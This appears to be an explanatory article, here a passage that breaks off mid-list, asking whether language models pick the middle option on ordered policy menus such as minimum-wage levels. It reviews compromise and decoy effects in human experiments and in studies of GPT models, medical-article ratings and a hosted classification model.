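# Do Language Models Default to the Middle Option on Contested Policy Questions?

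## What does it mean to default to the middle option?

To measure the political leanings of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often turn a policy question into a list of options and have the model pick one. When the options can be ranked along one dimension, such as an amount of money or the strictness of a rule, the list is an ordered menu. An ordered menu with an odd number of options has a middle option, with equally many options on either side. A model defaults to the middle if it picks that option because of its position in the menu, and would have picked a different policy if the menu had been longer at one end.

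The federal minimum wage in the United States is one example. It is $7.25 an hour and last rose in 2009, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*. A question about it could offer four levels: $7.25, $12, $17 and $22. Most of these come from current law or actual proposals. In *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bill to Raise the National Minimum Wage* (2026), Senator Wyden's office announced a bill that would raise the wage to $12 at once and later to $25. Senator Sanders's office's *Fact Sheet Raise the Wage Act of 2025* describes an increase to $17 by 2030. The $22 option falls between the $20 that Sanders demanded after the November 2026 midterms and the $25 in the Wyden bill.

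A chooser who always takes the middle option picks $12 when shown only the lowest three levels and $17 when shown only the highest three. Both menus include $12 and $17, so this chooser prefers $12 to $17 on the first menu and $17 to $12 on the second. The preference reversed because the menu's writer offered different options, since nothing about wages, prices or jobs changed.

A chooser with a fixed view behaves differently. Suppose each chooser has a favourite wage and takes whichever listed option lies nearest to it:

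| Chooser | Picks from $7.25, $12, $17 | Picks from $12, $17, $22 |
|---|---|---|
| Favours $7.25 | $7.25 | $12 |
| Favours $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Favours $17 | $17 | $17 |
| Favours $22 | $17 | $22 |
| Always takes the middle | $12 | $17 |

No chooser with one fixed favourite on the menu would give the answers in the last row, though a chooser exactly torn between $12 and $17 could give them by luck, which is one reason to ask more than once. It takes both columns to identify the middle-taker, who gives the same answer as a supporter of $12 in the left column and the same answer as a supporter of $17 in the right.

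### Five meanings of "the middle"

People who say that a model "goes for the middle" can mean several things, and on a real survey question these meanings refer to different options. Civiqs' *Minimum Wage* (2026), a running poll of American registered voters, offers five wage levels. On 13 November 2026, 5% chose less than $7.25, 13% chose $7.25, 17% chose $10.10, 24% chose $15 and 30% chose more than $15, while 11% were unsure.

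The middle option on this menu is $10.10, with two levels below it and two above, whatever order the options are printed in. If a tester shuffles them and $15 lands in the middle of the printed list, a model that leans towards the third line or the letter C will pick $15 for reasons unrelated to wages, which is an order effect. Placement affects people too. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found that the strength of this effect, a well-known distortion of choice, depended on which option was at the top, in the centre and at the bottom of the display.

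A labelled neutral category is a separate case. A survey might give the statement "the minimum wage should rise to $17" and an answer scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" at the centre. Choosing that category is a midpoint response. It doesn't commit the respondent to any wage, whereas choosing $10.10 from the Civiqs menu commits them to a raise of $2.85. The Civiqs menu has no midpoint response, because "unsure" is a way of declining to answer and isn't part of the ranking.

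Another possible middle is the centre of public opinion. In the Civiqs poll, 35% of respondents chose $10.10 or less and 59% chose $15 or less. Half of the 89% who gave a view is 44.5%, so the median voter with an opinion is at $15, one step above the middle of the menu. This centre is hard to pin down. Civiqs found that 54% want $15 or more, while Rasmussen Reports' *Minimum Wage*, from the same month, puts that share at 45% of adults, with 59% wanting at least $12.50. The two pollsters ask different populations, and Rasmussen asks about the area where the respondent lives. Their menus may also differ in a way that matters. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), the questionnaire for its April survey, lists three levels between $7.25 and $15 where Civiqs lists one, and the way a menu divides a range can shift the answers (partition dependence).

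Finally, "the middle" can mean leaving things as they are. Current federal law is the second-lowest level on the Civiqs menu and the lowest of the four in the running example, so on both menus a model that favours current policy and a model that favours the middle give different answers. They would give the same answer on a menu of $5.15, $7.25 and $12, where current federal law is the middle option. Georgia and Wyoming still have a state minimum of $5.15 on their books, although the federal minimum overrides it. Current policy also varies by state. Stanton gives Washington's state minimum as $17.13, so a minimum-wage worker there might reasonably regard $17 as no change.

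On one ordinary poll question, the middle answer choice is $10.10, the centre of opinion is $15 and the current federal minimum wage is $7.25. Below, "middle option" means the middle answer choice.

### What a consistent chooser may not do

Economists and psychologists have worked out rules that choices should obey if the value of each option doesn't depend on the other options available. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) review these rules in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. In their notation, p(A|{A,B}) is the probability of choosing A when the available options are A and B. Probabilities are useful here because both people and language models give different answers on different occasions.

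Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that a third option should not change the relative preference between the first two. If $12 beats $17 when $7.25 is also available, it should still beat $17 when $22 is available instead. The always-middle chooser breaks this rule outright. A stricter version, which Rieskamp and colleagues trace to the psychologist Duncan Luce, requires the ratio of the two probabilities to stay constant:

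p(A|{A,B}) / p(B|{A,B}) = p(A|S) / p(B|S)

where S is any larger menu that contains both. If people choose A twice as often as B from the pair, they should still choose it twice as often from a menu of three or of ten.

Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any option already on it. In symbols, if menu Y is part of a larger menu X, then p(A|Y) ≥ p(A|X) for every A in Y. A chooser can violate regularity while satisfying the weaker form of independence, or the reverse.

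The compromise effect is a departure from independence in which an option gains share relative to a rival when a new, more extreme option puts it in the middle. Simonson (1989) predicted and named the effect in *Choice Based on Reasons*, using two products, B and C, and a third, D, that lies beyond C. Suppose B costs $12, C costs $17 and D costs $22, and 100 people split evenly between B and C when those are the only options. When D is added, 20 choose B, 55 choose C and 25 choose D.

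To see how far C has gained on B, leave out everyone who chose D and work out C's share of the rest:

relative share of C = p(C) / (p(B) + p(C)) = 55 / (20 + 55) = 73%

Before D was added, C received 50% of the choices that went to either B or C. Under Luce's ratio rule, this share would have stayed at 50%, with D taking 25% of all choices and B and C taking 37.5% each. C's share of all choices also rose, from 50% to 55%, which violates regularity.

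A compromise effect can occur without violating regularity. If the result had been 30, 45 and 25, C's relative share would have risen to 60% even though its own share fell from 50 to 45. Simonson and Tversky (1992) make the same point in *Choice in Context*, which is why they measure the effect with relative shares. Testing only for a rise in the middle option's own share would miss these milder cases.

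The proportional split is a simple benchmark, but it often predicts choices wrongly. Some of the 50 who chose $17 from the pair may have wanted more and taken $17 as the closest option. If half of them move to $22 when it appears, the result is 50, 25 and 25, and the relative share of $17 drops to 33%. Each person has chosen consistently, but the group's choices violate Luce's ratio rule. Rieskamp and colleagues discuss a textbook example in which travellers choose between a car and a blue bus. When a red bus is added, it takes riders mostly from the blue one. Simonson and Tversky argue that, under plausible conditions, people who simply choose what they value most will make the middle option lose relatively more than the far extreme, which is the opposite of a compromise effect.

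| Result after $22 joins the menu | $12 | $17 | $22 | Relative share of $17 | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring option loses most | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33% | holds |
| Proportional split | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 50% | holds |
| Mild compromise effect | 30 | 45 | 25 | 60% | holds |
| Strong compromise effect | 20 | 55 | 25 | 73% | broken |

The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, occurs when an option gains share because someone adds another that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate this with two laptops. One weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, and the other weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. The decoy weighs 3.5 pounds and also has a 13-inch display. It is heavier than the second laptop and no better in any way, but it is lighter than the first. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy the decoy,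 yet adding it makes the 3-pound laptop more popular. A decoy effect always breaks regularity because it increases an existing option's share.

A list of wages alone can't include a decoy, because some people want $22 and don't see it as a worse version of $17. A decoy needs a second attribute, such as timing. A tester could add "$17 by 2034" to a menu of "$12 now" and "$17 by 2030". Supporters of a quick raise would see the new option as clearly worse than "$17 by 2030", but opponents of any raise might well prefer it. People disagree about which direction is better on contested questions, so it is hard to construct an option that is clearly worse to everybody. The compromise effect is therefore the more natural thing to look for in a policy menu.

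Researchers have applied both ideas to language models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) compares a control menu of two products with a treatment menu that adds a decoy, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) adds a third candidate to a choice between two job applicants. The second paper treats the candidate with the most balanced qualifications as the compromise.

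### How a model produces a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

where s(i) is the score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. If the prompt labels three wages A, B and C and asks for a letter, a tester with access to these numbers can read off the probability of each letter. Many companies do not expose them, and many current models write out a stretch of reasoning first, so that the probability of the final letter depends on what the model has just written. The usual remedy is repeated sampling: put the same question in many fresh conversations and count the answers. A model in a fresh conversation ordinarily has no memory of its earlier answer, so a tester can show it both menus without the first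 choice colouring the second. Simonson and Tversky had to give their different menus to different groups of people.

The formula above has the same form as the multinomial logit, which Rieskamp and colleagues describe as the most common model of this type in economics. With fixed scores, it obeys Luce's ratio rule exactly, since a new option only adds a term to the denominator and shrinks the existing shares by the same proportion. A language model can still show a compromise effect because its scores are not fixed. It computes them from the whole prompt, so adding "$22" to the prompt can also raise or lower the scores of $12 and $17.

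How the tester turns probabilities into answers also matters. Some tests set the model to output its most probable token every time. A model with probabilities of 20%, 55% and 25% then answers $17 on every run, so its answers look unanimous. With two options, a shift from 55–45 to 45–55 reverses every recorded answer, while a much larger shift from 95–5 to 55–45 reverses none. Testers can avoid this problem by sampling repeatedly and reporting the share of each answer, or by reporting the probabilities themselves.

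Most such tests use forced choice, in which the model must name one listed option and may not explain or decline. In ordinary conversation, a model asked about the minimum wage might lay out the arguments or answer that the right level depends on local living costs. Forced-choice results are easy to count, but the model might never have picked one of the options if it had been free to answer differently.

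The answers a model gives on its own depend heavily on post-training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters (or models standing in for them) prefer. This later stage can change the scores of particular policies as well as general habits such as hedging, refusing or avoiding extremes. A preference for the middle could therefore come from either stage, and testing only the finished model isn't enough to determine which.

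### Why a single middle answer proves little

Suppose a model chooses among minimum wages of $7.25, $12 and $17, and picks $12 in all 100 runs. It may be defaulting to the middle, or it may favour $12 itself, perhaps because its training text contains many arguments for a modest raise. It may be tracking popularity, since a YouGov poll that Stanton cites found 73% support for raising the minimum wage to $12, against 68% for $15. It may also have a habit of answering "B", the label of the $12 option. More runs on the same menu cannot distinguish these explanations, because all of them fit every run.

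Changing the options can help distinguish a preference for the middle from a preference for a particular answer. If a model chose $12 when it was the middle option, it can be offered $12, $17 and $22 instead. A model that favours $12 should still choose it, while one that defaults to the middle should switch to $17. Reordering the options also shows whether the model habitually answers "B". The evidence for a preference for the middle is that the model's answer changes with the middle option across different sets of options.

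Even that pattern has a fairly innocent explanation, because the menu itself carries information. Simonson and Tversky point out that a shopper who has just seen computer memory at a high price can reasonably conclude that a lower price is a good deal. Similarly, a model might take a menu that runs up to $22 as a sign that $17 is a moderate proposal where the questioner lives. One check is to describe all four wage levels to the model before showing it any three of them, so that it has the same background information for both menus. Simonson and Tversky did something similar when they had people look over five cameras before choosing from two or three.

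## How do people choose when an extreme option or a decoy is added?

Most of the evidence on added options comes from students choosing between beers, cars and televisions. Products suit these experiments because each can be described with two numbers, so researchers can easily add an option that is plainly worse than another or more extreme than the rest. Policies are harder to reduce to two numbers, and people hold stronger views about them. The product experiments therefore show which effects to look for when people choose between policies, but they are a poor guide to how large those effects would be.

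### Adding a decoy

For years regularity was the only rule of choice that seemed to hold everywhere. Luce wrote in 1977 that no experiment had contradicted it. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) then reported one that did. In it, 153 business students made choices about cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Each menu had a target and a competitor, each better than the other on one of two attributes. Some menus also had a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor.

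Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They had picked a decoy in only 2% of their earlier choices. Of the remaining choices, 109 changed between sessions, and in 63% of those the student had chosen the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it. Overall, the target's share was only three points higher with the decoy, at 56% compared with 53%. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. They found larger effects when they compared separate groups, where one car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

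An option that almost nobody wants can still change what people choose, for several possible reasons. Suppose the target is a cheap beer, and the competitor costs 80 cents more and scores 20 points higher for quality. A decoy with even lower quality than the target stretches the range of quality on the menu to 30 points, so the competitor's 20-point lead may look smaller. A decoy priced between the two beers may make 80 cents feel like a bigger saving. Alternatively, people may just be saving themselves effort. The target is easier to compare with the decoy than with the competitor, and someone who settles for the easier comparison ends up choosing the target.

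Later work gave little support to the idea about range. Simonson and Tversky cite a 1983 experiment in which stretching the range had no significant effect, but changing the rate of tradeoff between the two attributes did. Their own explanation, tradeoff contrast, is based on that rate. It holds that an option looks better when the menu also contains a comparison in which extra quality costs more.

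One experiment used microwave ovens from a shop catalogue. Sixty people chose between a small Emerson and a larger Panasonic, both at 35% off, and 57% chose the Emerson. Another sixty were also offered a slightly larger Panasonic at only 10% off, which cost $63 more than the first Panasonic. Only 13% chose it, but the first Panasonic's share rose from 43% to 60% and the Emerson's fell to 27%. Everyone had looked over five ovens beforehand, so they learned nothing new from seeing the third oven among the options.

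Comparisons from earlier questions can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for a book or a compact disc. Half of them first saw choices in which an extra coupon cost $5 in cash, and half saw choices in which it cost $15. Everyone then faced the same pairs, such as $47 and five coupons against $37 and six. Of the people who had first seen the $5 coupons, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 coupons. The earlier choices gave people little apparent reason to change how much they valued a book. Earlier questions could also affect answers in a questionnaire that asks about several wage menus in a row.

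### Where the decoy effect fails

Hasan and colleagues review several attempts since 2014 that failed to produce the decoy effect. In one, people chose between pictures of an apple and an orange, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Adding the spoiled fruit did not make people more likely to choose the good fruit of the same kind. Yang and Lynn found no effect with images or verbal descriptions, for instance when they added a lesser cola to a choice between Coca-Cola and Sprite. Some experiments have found a repulsion effect, in which the decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it was meant to favour. The critics concluded that the decoy effect is limited to artificial experiments in which people compare tables of numbers.

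Huber and co-authors replied that the effect needs certain conditions, which *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) summarises. People must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, and they must weigh the attributes in roughly similar ways. They must notice that the decoy is worse than the target, without strongly liking or disliking the decoy itself. This reply explains many of the failures, but not all. Trendl and colleagues met all of these conditions in 2021 with a choice between films and found an effect of precisely zero.

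*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* proposes one more condition, that the decoy must be worse than the target but not worse than the competitor when people compare whole options. In a task where people pick the largest rectangle, for example, the target might be 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, so it meets the usual definition of a decoy. But its area is 40, while the other two each have an area of 50. Someone who judges by area sees that the decoy is smaller than both, so it gives the target no advantage.

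A condition like this could excuse any failed experiment, since a defender can always say afterwards that the decoy was faulty. Measuring the comparisons separately guards against that. 67 students first saw the shapes in pairs, and star-shaped decoys lost much more clearly to the target than to the competitor, while rectangular decoys showed a weaker difference. When three shapes were then shown at once in a triangular arrangement, where earlier experiments had found reversals, the stars produced a normal decoy effect and the rectangles produced roughly none.

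The largest test here is the registered report by Hasan and colleagues, who fixed their design and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 2,293 Americans online and showed them options in 24 combinations of format and order. For each product, the decoy was equally likely to favour either of the two main options, so without an effect the target (the favoured option) should win half of the choices that went to either main option. It won about 60%, and the effect was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations. The effect was a little stronger with numbers (62%) than with bar graphs (58%). Order mattered more, with the target winning 66% when the options ran decoy, target, competitor, and 56% when they ran target, competitor, decoy.

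These results show that the effect doesn't need numbers. They don't explain the film results, because every option in the experiment still had two clear ratings, shown as digits or bars. The effect also varied by product. For two products that the researchers took from an earlier study with strong effects, 20 of the 24 combinations were significant, compared with 11 of 24 for three products with newly invented values.

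Contested policies meet only some of the conditions for a decoy effect. A minimum wage is a number, and most people can see that the same raise is slower if it takes effect four years later. But many voters already have a strong preference between $12 and $17, and they disagree about how to weigh workers' pay against employers' costs. If a policy decoy has no effect, the people or models who saw it may have had firm views, so the result would not show that their choices are generally unaffected by the other options on a menu.

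### Adding an extreme option

In his main experiment, Simonson tested the compromise effect on 372 marketing students at three universities. For calculators, he used five models, ranging from one with 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair to one with 40 functions and a 9% chance. One group chose from the first three models, another from the middle three and another from the last three. The overlapping wage menus described earlier have the same design.

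| Option | Share when in the middle | Share when not in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator with 16 functions | 48% | 26% |
| Calculator with 24 functions | 45% | 36% and 47% |
| Calculator with 32 functions | 40% | 29% |
| Television at $299 | 48% | 23% |
| Television at $350 | 51% | 43% |

The calculator with 24 functions appeared on all three menus, so it has two figures in the last column. In one of those two cases, people chose it slightly more often when it was at the end than when it was in the middle. Across all eleven comparisons in the experiment, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

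This is a large effect, but most of the students who chose a calculator did not take the middle one. Even the most popular middle calculator got 48%, compared with the 100% it would have got if every student always took the middle option. A compromise effect in a group means that position changed some of the choices, but most people may still have chosen for other reasons. The same is true of a model that picks the middle wage in half of its runs.

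New options can draw choices away from similar ones, so Simonson also described some options that the students could not choose. Nobody could switch to these unavailable options, so any change had to come from the comparison. The share of students choosing a 12-hour battery was 66% when an unavailable battery put it in the middle and 40% when it was not in the middle. A $22 minimum wage might similarly raise support for $17 without being on offer. If a prompt describes four wages and then offers three of them, the fourth may act as an unavailable option. Describing all four at the start and presenting the menu later, as Simonson and Tversky did with their ovens, may reduce the risk.

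Simonson and Tversky explain the preference for the middle option by extending loss aversion, the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They suggest that people treat an option's disadvantages relative to the other options like losses. Each extreme option has a large disadvantage relative to the opposite extreme, while the middle option has only small disadvantages. They call this preference extremeness aversion.

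A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work for wages. Suppose a voter thinks each step up the menu is one unit better for low-paid workers and one unit worse for employers, and suppose a disadvantage counts twice as much as an equal advantage. Between $12 and $17, each option has an advantage of 1 and a disadvantage of 1, so each scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the voter is undecided. Now add $22. The scores are sums over both comparisons:

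- $12: −1 against $17, and 2 − 4 = −2 against $22, for a total of −3
- $17: −1 against each neighbour, for a total of −2
- $22: −1 against $17, and −2 against $12, for a total of −3

The voter now chooses the middle option, although their view of each wage has not changed. If advantages and disadvantages counted equally, every total would be zero and the voter would still be undecided. A voter who cared much more about pay than about employers' costs would choose $22 anyway, so on this account the effect should be largest among people who find the choice close.

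### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Simonson had proposed a different explanation three years earlier, which covers decoys as well as middle options. In this account, people who don't know which attribute matters more can't tell which option is best, so they look for a reason to choose one. "Quality matters more than price" doesn't help, because that is what they are unsure about. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, which is better than the decoy whichever attribute matters more. A middle option gives them a weaker reason, that it offers some of both attributes.

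When other people will judge the choice and the chooser doesn't know their tastes either, a reason that holds for everyone becomes more valuable. The middle option also becomes safer, because it can't be very far from what any judge would have wanted. Simonson therefore predicted that both effects would grow when people expected others to evaluate their choices.

To test this, he promised half of his 372 students confidentiality. He told the rest that a booklet would list their choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices and that they might have to justify them. As he predicted, the decoy effect was larger among students who expected evaluation. Among students promised confidentiality, 42% chose a $1.90 beer when the decoy favoured it and 26% when the decoy favoured its rival, a gap of 16 points. Among those expecting evaluation, the shares were 44% and 11%, a gap of 33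 points. Averaged over the two beers and two cars, the gap was 17 points wider for students who expected evaluation.

The compromise effect barely changed. It had been significantly stronger under evaluation in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main experiment the average difference was 2.6 points. Simonson also fitted a logit model of the kind described earlier. His estimates of what context adds to an option's score were:

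- decoy: 1.17 if the option is the target, plus 0.44 if others will evaluate the choice
- compromise: 0.63 if the option is in the middle, plus 0.05 if others will evaluate the choice

Adding x to an option's score multiplies its odds against any other option by e^x. Being the target multiplied an option's odds by about 3.2, and by a further 1.6 when people expected to be evaluated. Being in the middle multiplied the odds by about 1.9, and by a further 1.05 when people expected to be evaluated, though that last increase is well within the margin of error.

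Simonson suspects that the threat of evaluation was too weak at two of the three universities. The predicted difference did appear at the third, his own. He may be right, but this is weak evidence because he looked at this subgroup after the overall result had gone against his prediction. Even the students who expected evaluation rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 out of 10.

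A follow-up experiment suggests another reason for the mixed result. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to each choice. The students expected a middle option to draw less criticism, but they did not think it would be easier to justify. When he asked whom they would criticise more, 65 named a student who tends to avoid middle options and 35 named one who tends to pick them. Some described the student who picks them as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". So people seem to pick the middle more to avoid blame than because it is easier to defend, and how well this works depends on the audience.

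People also tended to deliberate longer when they chose the middle option. In a further study, graduate students thought aloud while choosing. When they chose the middle option, 71% of the transcripts were longer than the median, against 32% when they chose another option. Those who chose the middle were more likely to say the decision was hard, and most of them said they chose it because it was in the middle. This fits Simonson's account, in which people weigh the attributes, fail to reach a clear preference and then use the middle to break the tie.

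*Context Effects without Context* (2005) finds that people also use attribute balance as a reason for choosing an option, meaning that the option scores about equally on its different attributes. Balance also changed how much the need for justification affected extremeness aversion. A list of wages has no attribute balance, but a package of policies might, so a test using packages would have to separate a preference for balanced packages from a preference for the middle option.

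The need to justify a choice can't fully explain the decoy effect. Hasan and colleagues cite experiments that found it in honeybees, frogs and slime moulds, which don't have to justify their choices to others. Some simpler process of comparison must be able to produce the same pattern. People may have that process too, and concern for others' opinions may strengthen its effect.

### From products to policies

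Kaisa Herne's *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) tested both decoys and compromise options on political choices. The options were stylised government programmes described by numbers on several attributes, and adding a third programme reversed some preferences between the other two. This is closer to a policy menu than a choice of beers is, but the programmes had no party or history attached. People probably had few fixed opinions about them, and both effects should be strongest under those conditions.

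Another weakness of product experiments is that people usually don't get what they choose, so a careless answer has no consequences for them. *The Effects of Decoy Gambles on Individual Choice* (Herne, 1999) used gambles for real money instead of products and still found decoy effects. Its decoys included options that made the target a compromise. Carelessness therefore can't explain the effects in general. However, survey answers about policy mostly have no consequences, and researchers can't change that by using real money.

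An extreme proposal can also help a moderate one in a way that product experiments don't capture. Political commentators call the range of policies that the public considers acceptable the "Overton window", and some activists try to shift it by arguing for positions well outside it. For example, a voter who wants a moderate minimum wage and has heard only of $12 and $17 may see $17 as the left-wing proposal. After a campaign for $30, she may see $17 as moderate.

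Survey experiments on American policy issues support this idea. Adding an extreme policy made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist to respondents and raised support for it. Respondents' own positions showed no sign of moving, so the extreme policy seems to have changed where they thought the other policies stood.

Those respondents differ from the people in Simonson's account, who take the middle option because they don't know what they want. Voters in the survey experiments may know they want something moderate and use the list of proposals to work out which one that is. In both cases, support for $17 rises when a more extreme wage is added, so researchers can't distinguish the two from choices alone. Asking people to place each policy on a left-to-right scale, with and without the extreme option, can help. If $17 gains support but people place it at the same point on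 the scale, a change in how they see the policy probably doesn't explain the gain.

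## Do language models show compromise and decoy effects?

Adding a third option changes what language models choose. In hiring experiments, the changes often resemble those seen in people, but in some other tasks they go in the opposite direction. Researchers have run these tests with job candidates, investments, customer messages and medical articles. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that adds an extreme or clearly worse policy to a set of political options.

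### Hiring with a decoy

Kremena Valkanova and Pencho Yordanov ran the most detailed early test, in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They told two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as a fair and experienced recruiter and fill one of six jobs, from welder to social psychologist. The prompt named two qualifications for each job and stated that they were equally important. For a nurse, the candidates were:

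| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target and the competitor mirrored each other, so a recruiter who followed the instructions had no reason to prefer either. The decoy had less experience than the target in both areas, but more patient-care experience than the competitor. For the engineer and psychologist roles, where one qualification was a degree, the target had a PhD and three years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy had a master's degree and two years.

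The models had to answer with a single letter, and both strongly favoured certain letters or positions. Valkanova and Yordanov therefore presented the options in each menu in all six orders and averaged the results. They could read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly, but for GPT-4 they collected 100 answers per order, or 600 per menu.

Adding the decoy raised the target's probability in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4, the exception being mechanical engineer. Each rise breaks regularity, because adding an option made an existing one more popular. The average rise was larger for GPT-4, though the paper charts the rises by job and doesn't state an average. An average would also hide how the change came about, because GPT-4's answers within one order were often nearly unanimous. In one order of the nurse menu, it almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost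 always chose it with the decoy. The six orders count equally, so one such reversal raises the job's average by about 17 percentage points.

This also limits what the significance tests can show. They treat GPT-4's 600 answers as independent, but when a model repeats itself within each order, the number of independent answers is closer to six. The tests mostly show that GPT-4 would answer the same prompts the same way again. The agreement across jobs and the results when the decoy moved are better evidence for a general effect.

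### Moving the third candidate

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the third candidate every possible pair of qualifications, with experience ranging from one to eight years. A third candidate worse than only the target generally helped the target, one worse than only the competitor helped the competitor, and one worse than both made little difference. This pattern would not appear if a longer prompt simply confused the models.

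The most effective position for a decoy depended on the type of qualification. The effect was strongest for years of experience when the decoy was worse than the target on both counts, and for degrees when the decoy held the same degree as the target. Giving the decoy the target's degree produced a clear effect for the mechanical engineer, the one job where GPT-4 had shown no effect with the original decoy. A single failed decoy is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune to the effect.

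Some of the third candidates were better than the target. In the prompt, these candidates had no valid work permit, which made them unavailable, like the extra batteries in Simonson's experiment. They also tended to help the target, though less consistently.

The same maps contain the compromise effect. Suppose the third candidate has one year of the first qualification and eight of the second. The three candidates then form a line:

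- third candidate: 1 year and 8 years
- target: 3 years and 6 years
- competitor: 6 years and 3 years

Each candidate has nine years in total, so nobody is better overall, but the target is now in the middle. GPT-4 became more likely to choose the target, and GPT-3.5 showed much weaker signs of the same change. The paper attributes this to the target having the most balanced qualifications. But the target and the competitor are equally lopsided, with a gap of three years each, so the target's middle position can explain why it gained, while balance in that sense can't. Of the hiring evidence, this is the closest to a wage menu, where each step up also gives more of one thing and less of another.

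The target's probability fell markedly when the third candidate was the balanced one and stood between the other two. This result is harder to interpret because, under Luce's ratio rule, adding a third candidate of equal merit would lower the target's probability from 50% to 33% even without a compromise effect. The case with the target in the middle is more informative because the target gained share even though a candidate had been added.

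Features irrelevant to the job also mattered. When Valkanova and Yordanov used "his" or "her" to give the candidates genders, the decoy helped the target in GPT-3.5's choices only if the two had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no such difference on average. A shared gender may make the target and decoy easier to compare, which fits the idea that people settle for the easiest comparison. If this explanation is right, a shared party label might have a similar effect with two policies, but that is a guess.

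### A warning that didn't help

Valkanova and Yordanov then added a long warning to the prompt. It explained the decoy effect, worked through an example with interpreters, and advised the models to define the criteria first, compare candidates in pairs, ignore anyone who is worse than another candidate on every count, and take their time. On average, the warning made no significant difference. For GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly strengthened it for the other jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

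These null results don't rule out a moderate benefit from the warning, because the tests compared averages over only six jobs. The models also had no way to follow the advice, since comparing candidates in pairs takes several steps and the prompt allowed only a one-letter answer. The same warning might help a model that can write out its comparisons before answering, but the experiment didn't test that.

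### Advice and ratings

In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models both by making them choose an option and by asking them for advice, which is closer to how most people use chatbots. They looked for compromise, decoy and repulsion effects, and for a similarity effect, in which a new option takes share mainly from the options most like it. They found all four, though where each one appeared differed somewhat from the human pattern. The other options also affected the models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons. This matters for policy questions because it suggests that the effects aren't just a product of forced choice. The published version is a one-page abstract without effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the shift in advice was large enough to matter to a reader.

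Decoy and repulsion effects are opposites, and similarity and compromise effects are opposites in practice. Adding a $22 minimum wage to a choice between $12 and $17 should hurt $17 more than $12 if the similarity effect dominates, but help $17 relative to $12 if the compromise effect does. So even if a model shows all four effects, we have to predict its response to a particular set of options from where the new option sits.

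In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults worked through four scenarios, including a decoy test, and some saw advice from an AI. The advice could make people's decisions less biased, depending on the AI's design and the bias in question, so a model doesn't necessarily pass its biases on to the people it advises.

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) used a different kind of test, in which people and nine language models rated the credibility of medical articles, some of which contained misinformation. Adding a more blatantly false article as a decoy could make the other false article seem more credible, and this happened more widely with the models than with people. The effect was strong when a prompt covered a whole search session and much weaker when it covered a single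 query.

Ratings differ from choices because one article's rating can rise without any other falling, so this result doesn't test regularity. It does suggest that a model could call the same wage proposal more reasonable after seeing a more extreme one. The comparison between models is less reliable because the results table repeats figures for Llama models under the names Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which looks like a copying error.

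### When the new option hurts its neighbour

The largest test of added options is evidence against the decoy effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In one task, the text was a message from a bank customer and the options were things the customer might want. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. They offered the correct option and the strongest wrong option, then added a third and measured how the odds between the first two changed.

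Every type of added label changed the odds by more than the model's ordinary variation between runs. After correction for that variation, the typical change was a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2.

The effect was the reverse of a decoy effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. Adding a label similar to the right answer made no detectable difference when it came last in the list. Rajput and colleagues had specified in advance what would count as a decoy effect, and their data ruled it out. But their added labels were similar to an existing one without being clearly worse versions of it, and each message had a correct answer. The hiring prompts had neither feature, so the two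 sets of results don't contradict each other.

Rajput and colleagues also compared Jev with two small models that work in different ways:

- Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores into shares. Adding an option barely changed its odds, by a factor of at most 1.03.
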